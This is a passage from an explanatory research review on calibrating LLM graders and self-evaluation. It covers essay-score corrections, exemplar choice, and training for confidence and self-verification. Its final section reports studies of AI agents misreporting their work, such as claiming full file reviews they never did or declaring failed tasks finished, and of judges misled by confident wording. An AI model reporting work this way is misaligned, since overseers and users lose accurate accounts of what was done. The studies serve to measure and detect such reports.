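The simplest correction adds the difference between the human and model averages on the anchor essays to the model's score for each new essay. If the model averages 500 on the anchors and people average 650, every new score rises by 150. A linear correction can also stretch or shrink the scale, using s′ = a + bs, where s is the model's score, s′ is the corrected score, and a and b are estimated from the anchors. Equipercentile correction replaces each model score with the human score at the same percentile among the anchors, so the model's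 80th-percentile score becomes the human 80th-percentile score.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Root mean squared error on other essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Shift | 10 | 167 |
| Shift | 30 | 162 |
| Shift | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved most of the gain from shifting, and the error that remained was much larger than the error removed. Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, which means fitting chance features of the anchors. Simple arithmetic gives another reason. If the human marks have a standard deviation of σ and the model's marks correlate with them at r, the errors after the best linear correction and after matching the human average and spread are

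$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The audit's figures imply a σ of about 180 points and an average r of about 0.52, which give errors of 154 and 176, almost exactly the reported values. When a grader often disagrees with people about individual essays, restoring the full human spread makes its errors larger. The best linear correction gives marks with only about half the human spread, so reducing the error partly conflicts with keeping a realistic range of scores. This helps to explain why the Durham exemplars lowered the error so much while narrowing the spread of marks.

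Correction also changes which mistakes a grader makes. At a pass mark of 600, the small model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After its marks were shifted based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Total mistakes more than halved, but over a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. A correction can also go out of date when the model is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

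Like isotonic regression, these corrections leave the order of the work essentially unchanged. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on four judge models and five datasets. Fourteen significantly reduced error, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Exemplars might improve the order because they can affect how the model evaluates the work.

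Correction is also of limited use when a grader gives most work the same score, because it can't separate a weak essay from a strong one if both received a 3. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Of the models' scores, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The researchers then used 100 human-scored essays to convert the best model's scores to the human scale. Agreement fell from 0.575 to 0.538 on weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, and the share of scores that were wrong by two or more points rose from 7% to 20%.

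Averaging the three best models before correcting gave a finer scale and a kappa of 0.621. Adding essay length raised kappa to 0.758, about the level of agreement between people, but Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in important decisions because it can reward padding. The newest models may need less help, since Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 on 50 of the essays without examples or correction (interval 0.59 to 0.85).

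Simple corrections suit small sets of labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear method with 100 labels matched a flexible one on average error and reproduced the distribution of scores better. With 1,500 labels, the flexible method did better on every measure. Careful choice of which samples to label also matters most when there are few of them. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), optimised selection did better than random selection for small sets, but the two were nearly equal by 128 samples.

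### Which examples to show, and how many

The marked examples should range from bad to good work. In the interview study, the best prompt used three examples, at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the scores. On one question, it raised weighted kappa from 0.215 with no examples to 0.363. Using only high-scoring examples reinforced the models' leniency. Using only low-scoring ones also worked worse than the full set, because the models could no longer recognise the better answers. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, one bad example did as well as a good and a bad one together, but the judge there only had to pick the best of four answers.

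Percentiles are a poor guide for choosing exemplars when nearly all the work is of similar quality, as in Durham. It would be better to look for pieces that several people agree differ clearly in quality, even if this means collecting unusually good and bad work. If no such pieces exist, the grader can learn little from exemplars beyond the usual mark.

In the Austrian study, the model guessed the grade of each example essay and then saw the correct grade. Examples chosen for their similarity to the new essay often misled the model. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed essay worked better. However, the researchers showed these essays from best to worst, and the model's grades came out too low. A developer could shuffle the order for each judgement and average the results, so that no one score always comes last.

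The best number of examples varies. Three was the limit for the Llama models in the interview study, but *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that ten worked best for GPT-4o among sets of two to ten, each split equally between positive and negative examples. The answers in that study were short, which may be why the model could use more of them. Ten long essays would fill much more of the prompt.

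Equal numbers of good and bad examples show the grader both ends of the scale but may mislead it about how often work fails. A developer can address this by stating the true proportion in the prompt or by correcting the average score afterwards. Written criteria may also help. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), six models grading assignments from a bioinformatics course were too generous with graded examples alone and stricter with a rubric alone. With both, their strictness fell between the two, although accuracy was similar in all three conditions. Examples can therefore make a grader more lenient, so a developer who wants to reduce overrating should not assume that any marked examples will help.

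A developer with 50 labelled samples of a model's own work could sensibly put three to ten in the prompt and hold out the rest. The developer could use some of the held-out samples to correct the average score and the others to compare rank correlation with and without the examples in the prompt. If the examples did not improve the correlation, the numerical correction alone would take less compute.

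## Training on good and bad samples of the model's own work

To train a model to judge its own work, a developer can use hundreds or thousands of its labelled answers, far more than a prompt can hold. Unlike a numerical correction to the scores, training can also change how the model ranks its answers.

### Answers labelled right or wrong

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues followed their true-or-false prompts with a training experiment. Their models learned to estimate, from a question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. For each trivia question, a model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained the question 20 times with a label for "I know" and 10 times with one for "I don't know", so the best estimate was two thirds. These are the results for the largest model:

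| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The four tasks were the first four in the table, so GSM8K was new to the model both times. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low estimates to nearly every Lambada question, and it needed Lambada samples to correct this. On GSM8K, the broader training improved calibration, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A model trained on labels from one kind of work may therefore overrate its work of another kind.

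The model had no answer to inspect, so it might only have learned which questions are hard. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The model that answered correctly gave an average estimate of 46% to 48%, compared with 41% for the other. The models seem to have learned mostly how hard questions are in general.

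Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge finished answers. Six small models from the LLaMA 2 and Mistral families answered about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong using an answer key or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then added a small set of trainable parameters to each model and trained it to predict the marks.

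On average, the trained models reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.716. The ECE depended heavily on a penalty for moving away from the model's original predictions. Without the penalty, ECE was 0.299, but AUROC was still 0.702. Training on the same labelled answers can therefore produce two models that rank work about equally well but differ widely in calibration.

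About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for a percentage, and were almost as useful as the full set. After about 5,000, each additional answer helped less.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to inspect answers or only to recognise hard questions. They kept the questions and labels but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one, so only the question could help predict the label. Models trained on this data did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than models trained on the real answers. Part of the gain therefore comes from recognising hard questions and the rest from judging the answers. This is some of the best evidence that labelled samples can teach a model more than its overall failure rate.

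After training, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2-7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2-7B did, so the skill was not specific to a model's own work. A developer who wants reliable scores for a weak model's work may do better to train a stronger model on the weak model's labelled answers.

The training data contained no programming, so the researchers used 62 easy coding problems to see how far the skill would carry over:

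| Model | Problems solved | ECE before and after training | AUROC before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.410, 0.464 | 0.569, 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.702, 0.214 | 0.662, 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527, 0.561 | 0.471, 0.702 |

Training improved discrimination (AUROC) for all three models but worsened calibration (ECE) for two, whereas labelled examples in prompts often improved calibration without improving discrimination. LLaMA-2-7B solved only two problems, so its AUROC is very imprecise, but with an accuracy of 3.2% and an ECE of 0.464, its average confidence after training must still have been at least 40 points too high.

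### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer and to judge its answers at the same time. The model writes several responses to each prompt, each response earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident mistake costs no more than a doubtful one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, corrected this with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence c after its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

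$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out at

$$E[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when c equals p, and the first grows with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. After RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was nearly the same. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. On six other benchmarks, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training, but the model remained overconfident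 on unfamiliar tasks. Its confidence in answers that could not all be right often added up to more than 100%.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) also measured the direction of the error in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They used a reward of 2c − c² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones, which is the RLCR formula written out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and a signed "overconfidence gap" fell from +0.523 to +0.045. This gap cannot be average confidence minus accuracy on the same answers, because ECE would then have been at least 0.523 before training. The drop in overconfidence is still clear from the wrong answers, 88.6% of which came with confidence above 70% before training and only 3.9% afterwards. The difference between confidence in right and wrong answers also widened, so the model had not just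 lowered all its scores.

### Self-Evaluation Elicitation

These rewards need answers that are either right or wrong. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to open-ended requests, such as advice and explanations, with a method called Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE). The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without post-training. After each response, it scored the response from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same response on the same scales without seeing the self-scores.

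If the self-scores were missing or unreadable, the reward was −1. Otherwise it combined a quality term Q with a calibration term C:

$$R = 0.7\,Q + 0.3\,C$$

$$Q=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{j_{\text{help}}}{9}+\frac{j_{\text{correct}}}{9}+\frac{j_{\text{coherent}}}{9}\right)$$

$$C=\left(1-\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}|s_a-j_a|\right)^{2}$$

Here s is a self-score and j is GPT-5.4's score. Complexity and verbosity count only towards C, because a longer or more complex answer is not necessarily better.

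For example, before training, the model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup, a rifle with its magazine behind the trigger.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Q is 11/27, or 0.41. The average gap between the two sets of scores is 3.4 points, so C is 0.39 and the reward is 0.40. With accurate self-scores, the same bad answer would have received a reward of 0.59. The model gains by scoring its poor work accurately, and gains more by also improving the work.

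Squaring the calibration term makes the first point of average error lower C by 0.21 and the fourth by only 0.14, although Zhang and colleagues squared it to put more pressure on large gaps. The square also discourages a model from predicting middling scores when it is unsure. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give a response all 1s or all 9s. Predicting all 5s yields a C of 0.31, while predicting either all 1s or all 9s yields 0.51 on average. Without the square, both approaches would yield 0.56.

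Unlike RLCR, this reward does not guarantee that the best answer earns the most. A dull answer with a predictable score could earn more than a slightly better one whose score is hard to predict. The results show no sign of this, since quality rose slightly.

### Training only the self-scores

A single reward tells the model little about which of its five scores was wrong. After each round of reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore added a supervised step. They took responses the model had just written, replaced its self-scores with GPT-5.4's, and trained the model to predict the new scores. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, covered only the score tokens:

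$$L=-\sum_{a=1}^{5}\log P(j_a\mid \text{prompt, response, earlier scores})$$

The model reads the response as context, but this step does not train it to write such a response, so it can learn from bad work without learning to imitate it.

SEE used 160 different prompts but far more labelled samples. In each of 15 cycles, the model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and GPT-5.4 scored up to 1,280 responses. Up to 400 of these went into the supervised step. Over the whole run, GPT-5.4 may have scored as many as 19,200 responses.

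The researchers describe the supervised step as leaving the answers unchanged, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. When they used the step without reinforcement learning, average quality on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 0.472, compared with 0.568 for the untrained model. The scores and the answers depend on the same parameters, so training one can change the other. The drop in quality may be smaller than these figures suggest, because GPT-5.4 still preferred the new answers in 47% of direct comparisons. Including the answers in the training loss also lowered full SEE's quality on Arena-Hard, from 0.575 to 0.507.

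### Balancing good and bad samples

Most of the model's responses got middling scores, so a random selection would contain few very good or very bad ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 responses deserve a 5, ten deserve a 1 and ten deserve a 9. A model that always predicts 5 is right 80% of the time. Predicting a different score improves its accuracy only when a response is fairly likely to be exceptional. Its average score is also correct, because it rates the ten worst responses four points too high and the ten best four points too low.

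SEE avoids this by sorting the responses into 25 cells, one for each combination of the five attributes and five score bands (0–1, 2–3 and so on up to 8–9). It then takes one unused response from each non-empty cell in turn until it has 400. In the invented example, with equal numbers of 1s, 5s and 9s, a model that always gave a 5 would be wrong two times out of three, so it would have to learn what distinguishes the three groups.

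A balanced sample overrepresents very bad and very good work, so a model trained only on such a sample could give extreme scores too often. SEE's reinforcement learning uses the natural mix of responses, which may counteract this.

The table gives the average of C, which the researchers call calibration. The column for reinforcement learning alone shows results for their adaptation of RLCR, which used SEE's reward and about 5,000 prompts but had no supervised step.

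| Benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | SEE, random selection | SEE, balanced selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.731 |

Balanced selection accounts for more than half of SEE's gain on AlpacaEval but only about a tenth of its gain on Arena-Hard. The researchers trained each version once, so the smallest differences could be chance. When they plotted C against GPT-5.4's scores, the untrained model did worst on very low and very high scores, whereas SEE did about equally well across the range, as one would expect if the balancing worked.

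### What the calibration measure leaves out

SEE's training directly rewards a higher C, so a rise in C is the easiest test for the method to pass. The errors that remain are also large. A C of 0.609 corresponds to an average gap of roughly 2 points out of 9 on each attribute, down from about 2.6 on WildBench before training.

C also doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating. If work deserves a 5, a self-score of 8 counts the same as a 2. Zhang and colleagues say the untrained model's scores are often overconfident, but they report no average signed error before or after training. Their only direct evidence of direction is two examples they chose, the rifle and a request for help with a flashcard program that kept shutting down. In the second, the untrained model gave its advice 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, while GPT-5.4 gave it 2 for both. After training, the model wrote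 a different answer and gave it 5 and 5, close to GPT-5.4's 5 and 4. Both examples are consistent with less overrating, but two selected cases can't show that it fell on average.

C also doesn't clearly measure how well a model tells good responses from bad ones. If GPT-5.4 gave a response 5 on every scale, random self-scores would average a C of about 0.53, and always answering 5 would give a perfect 1. Real scores vary, which makes guessing less successful. Even so, the untrained model's 0.517 and 0.504 only weakly support the researchers' claim that the ability was largely present before training. The researchers don't report a result for a model that always gives GPT-5.4's most common scores.

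Their other measure has a similar problem. On HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4's score was among the five digits the model considered most likely 77% of the time before training and 88% after. Choosing five of the ten digits at random would succeed 50% of the time, but always choosing GPT-5.4's five most common scores would do better. The plot across GPT-5.4's score range is stronger evidence that the model can tell good work from bad, because a model that always predicted the middle would do badly at both ends. A rank correlation between the self-scores and GPT-5.4's scores would have measured this more directly.

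### Models trained to check their own solutions

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a program can label solutions without a judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to judge whether their own solutions were correct. At each training step, each model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers then selected 128 solutions, half right and half wrong, from a wide range of problems. They rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, not for solving problems.

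They left out problems where all eight solutions were wrong, reasoning that these were too hard for the model and would teach it little. But users most need the model to notice its failure on these problems.

To test the models, the researchers had them judge solutions written by another model:

| Model | Correct verdicts, untrained | Correct verdicts, trained to solve | Correct verdicts, trained to verify |
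|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues found that verification training helped the smallest model most. After this training, that model also judged its own solutions much more accurately. For the largest model, ordinary practice at solving problems worked nearly as well as verification training.

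After training, combining the smallest model's verdicts with a majority vote over its solutions raised accuracy on the OlympiadBench problems from 25.8% to 27.2%. The untrained model's verdicts did not help. Verification training also improved first attempts, and its effect on accuracy was similar to that of training on solving.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) wanted a verifier that could also explain what was wrong with an attempt. Their method, STV, uses the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution. One copy of Qwen3-8B read an attempt together with the reference solution and produced a verdict and feedback. A second copy read only the attempt and learned to give the same response. It also received a reward when its verdict matched the answer key.

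STV has no step that balances right and wrong solutions. It trained on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, including many it had failed in all 32 attempts, so wrong solutions must have far outnumbered right ones. A verifier could have earned most of the reward for verdicts by rejecting everything. Learning the other copy's feedback encouraged it to examine each solution. Training on verdicts alone brought only a small improvement when the model revised its work, so the explanations seem to have mattered.

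Neither study reports how often the trained model still accepts a wrong solution. The largest Qwen2.5 model got 30.5% of its verdicts wrong, but these mistakes include rejecting correct solutions. If half the test solutions were wrong, the model could have accepted anywhere from 0% to 61% of the wrong ones.

The missing rate matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, 80% of those it accepts are right. If the model solves only one problem in ten, 69% of the accepted solutions are wrong, even though the verifier accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rates as before.

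Wu and Raghunathan report precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. In a loop where the model revised rejected solutions, STV's precision was three to five times the untrained verifier's when both accepted the same share of solutions. Many accepted solutions could still be wrong. If precision rose from 10% to 40%, for example, 60% of them would be wrong.

A stricter threshold alone would have reduced the share of solutions that STV accepted, so the higher precision suggests better discrimination. But some of the gain in precision may come from the feedback, because better feedback gives the verifier more correct solutions to accept. A separate test avoided this problem by having the verifiers choose among independent attempts, with no revision, and STV still produced better results. The untrained verifier also became more lenient with each round of revision, even though the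 solutions were no longer improving.

The verifier can correctly reject a solution without finding the error. In one example, about a watch that loses time, STV rightly rejects the solution but calls the student's figure of 140 hours incorrect, then arrives at 140 hours itself. Its feedback still improved overall. When the researchers supplied the true verdicts and varied only the feedback, STV's comments raised accuracy on the easier group of problems by 3.2 points more than the untrained model's comments did.

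### Inheriting the judge's errors

An obvious objection to SEE is that a model trained to predict a judge will learn the judge's mistakes too. Overrating can be split into two parts:

$$\bar s-\bar q=(\bar s-\bar j)+(\bar j-\bar q)$$

Here s is the average self-score, j is the average score from the judge, and q is the average score the work deserves. Training on the judge's scores can shrink the gap between s and j, but it doesn't affect the gap between j and q.

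Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same responses, although neither had taken part in training. These are the results on Arena-Hard:

| Judge | Quality of SEE's answers | Calibration, untrained | Calibration, SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.483 | 0.443 | 0.551 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.658 | 0.522 | 0.612 |

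Calibration improved on all four benchmarks according to both outside judges, so the model had learned more than GPT-5.4's peculiarities. Both judges also rated the trained model's answers higher than the untrained model's, which is some evidence that SEE had not filled the answers with features that only GPT-5.4 overvalues.

But the judges' average quality scores for these answers differed. On the 0-to-9 scale, Claude's average was 0.8 points lower than GPT-5.4's, and Gemini's was 0.7 points higher. If the model's average rating of its own work had matched GPT-5.4's, it would have been too high by Claude's standard and too low by Gemini's. No people scored the answers, so there is no way to tell which average is right. The three judges may also share errors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

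The objection also applies when the judge only marks answers right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks with people's in five subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of a model's accuracy was off by 8.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-4's by 4.5. The share of wrong marks may have been higher, because overly generous and overly harsh marks partly cancel out in the accuracy estimate.

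An imperfect judge can still be much more accurate than the model's own judgement. The model's 8 for the rifle answer could be right only if GPT-5.4's correctness score was seven points too low. Developers can reduce the judge's errors before training. GPT-5.4's prompt included other answers to the same request with human scores when these were available, which should have brought its scores closer to human standards. A developer could also have people score a sample of the model's work and use those scores to correct the judge's average, as Sunkavalli did with essays.

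Labelling samples with an answer key removes the judge's leniency, but it can still mislabel solutions. Chen and colleagues counted a solution as right if its final answer matched the reference, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning became a good example. A model trained on such labels may learn to approve the same reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer.

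## Agents that report success after failing

An agent usually ends a task by writing a short report on what it did. The report is a self-evaluation, and "done" is the highest mark the agent can give itself. A false "done" can leave a refund unpaid or a bug in place without anyone noticing.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' own records and found false or unsupported claims in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of disputed reports, one agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests but sending its changes to the wrong repository.

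### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each task had between 100 and 519 files, and the agent had to write a one-page brief and explain what its review had covered. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. They could therefore check any claim of a full review against the agent's record, without having to judge the work itself.

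The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Other runs: falsely claimed a full review | Other runs: did not mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
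| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews and had 40. In the most extreme example the researchers published, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported reading all of them in full.

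The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. But a user who reads the admission knows not to treat the review as complete.

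In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to share the reading among helper agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. These rates apply to demanding tasks, since the researchers chose large collections of files after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

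### Judges misled by confident wording

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows that it has not. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark, with eight models as the agents. The agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations, and in 36% of the failures the agent's last message claimed success. The rate was 13% for GPT-5.2, about 30% to 35% for two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the request should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

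These figures are shares of failed conversations. Most conversations succeeded, so false claims of success occurred in only 6% of all conversations. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 93% of all claims of success were true.

An agent's claim of success is much less reliable on hard tasks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents' own checks passed 90% of correct solutions and caught 61% of wrong ones. But most first attempts were wrong, so only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

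Advani also had five models act as judges, to see whether they could detect false success. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Removing the agent's last message improved the ranking for four of the five judges:

| Judge | AUROC, full conversation | AUROC, last message removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 |
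| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

A small rewriting test gives more direct evidence that wording affects the verdict. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of agents that had admitted failure so that the messages confidently reported success, and the rest of each conversation stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

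Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. That test is less informative because every run in it had failed, so even a perfect judge would have given them all the same low score and had an AUROC of 0.5. None of the judge prompts on either benchmark included labelled examples.

### Hidden and visible signs of success

Wording is not the only obstacle, because sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website over six rounds to attract more sign-ups. A hidden simulator calculated the sign-ups from four properties of the site, such as the size of the page and the number of steps. After each round, one of three methods decided whether to keep the change:

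| Basis of the decision | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The measured result | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The site started with about 33 sign-ups. Each method ran three times, for 54 rounds in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but 56% of its changes did not help. When it accepted changes based on its own claims, sign-ups peaked at an average of 95 and then fell as it kept accepting harmful changes.

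The judge could read the files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of sign-ups. The percentages correspond to 4 of 10 unhelpful changes and 5 of 8 helpful ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In one round, the judge approved a new header and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and sign-ups fell by 23. In another, it rejected the removal of a verification step because this would only add unverified accounts. Sign-ups would have risen by 7, but Park and Choi accept that the judge's reason was sound. Some of the judge's errors may therefore have occurred because the simulator was so simple.

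In a second task, success meant meeting five listed requirements, such as having exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge could now see everything it needed, and it made no mistakes.

The agent's own verdict was still unreliable, and half of the changes it accepted met no further requirement. Many of these were harmless edits, such as polished wording, made when the page already met all five requirements. The comparison is also uneven, because the judge had instructions to demand evidence and reject by default, while the self-verdict was only the agent's claim about its change. The agent might have done better if the researchers had asked it to check the page against the list of requirements.

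### What labelled examples could add

A judge can base its score only on the record it sees. If r is the record and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best possible score is

$$P(y=1\mid r)$$

Two runs with the same record must get the same score, even if only one of them succeeded. Labelled examples can bring that score closer to the probability that a run with that record succeeded, but they can't make the score differ between the two runs.

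*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received a success message that the researchers had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Suppose 100 runs end with that message and 30 of the returns never went through. Labelled examples could teach a judge to be 70% confident instead of certain, which would correct its calibration, but someone would still have to check the orders to find out which 30 had failed.

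Labelled examples had a better chance of helping with the sign-up task because the simulator applied the same rule in every round. Past changes labelled with their measured effects might have taught the judge that heavier pages lose sign-ups on this site. But the judge would have learned this from the new measurements, and no selection of good and bad web pages could have taught it without them.

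Examples might also prompt an agent to get the missing fact, as the evaluator in Anthropic's web design project did by trying each page in a browser. A general reminder to check would add little, since Luo and colleagues found that agents already checked 99.5% of their finished solutions, but often they lack the right standard. In 35 of the 45 failed tasks examined in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the agent had certified its own work. The agents could not see the official tests, so they had to invent their own.

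Labelled examples are more promising when the agent already has the evidence and ignores it. *RUIBench* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that controlled robots in this test, claimed completion in 82% and 71% of their failures. A judge that started fresh and saw only the final images the agent had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, even though Codex's judge used the same underlying model as Codex. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a true one.

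Smyth and colleagues' file reviews already contain a suitable pair of examples. In one review of a payments service, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files but reported reading all of them. In another run of the same task, it opened 167 and reported reading about 100 in full and searching the rest for particular faults. The model, task and amount of reading are nearly the same, so the main difference is whether the report matches the record.

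Pairs of good and bad examples might teach an agent to claim success less often without making its claims more accurate. In the browser tests, four agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs with a deliberate obstacle, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had still failed. A trial of such examples should therefore also measure how often agents succeed but don't report it.

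### The closest tests so far

No study published in 2026 appears to have given agents labelled examples of past failures before they reported on finished work. Park and Choi tested something similar. When a change was rejected, either by the judge or because of its measured result, the agent saw the reason before its next attempt. It still claimed that every later change was an improvement, and the share of unhelpful changes was 56% under all three methods. This is weak evidence against using examples, because the agent saw the outcomes of at most five earlier rounds. Its task was also to propose improvements, so it had little reason to describe a change as anything else.

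Yang and colleagues obtained a better result with a separate checker. They sorted 339 false or unsupported claims from past reports into 11 types, such as claiming completion when part of the task remained, and used these types to guide a detector built on GPT-6 Astra. They compared it with the same model and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims:

| | False or unsupported claims found | Share of alarms that were right |
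|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 60% | 79% |
| Detector guided by past failures | 87% | 91% |

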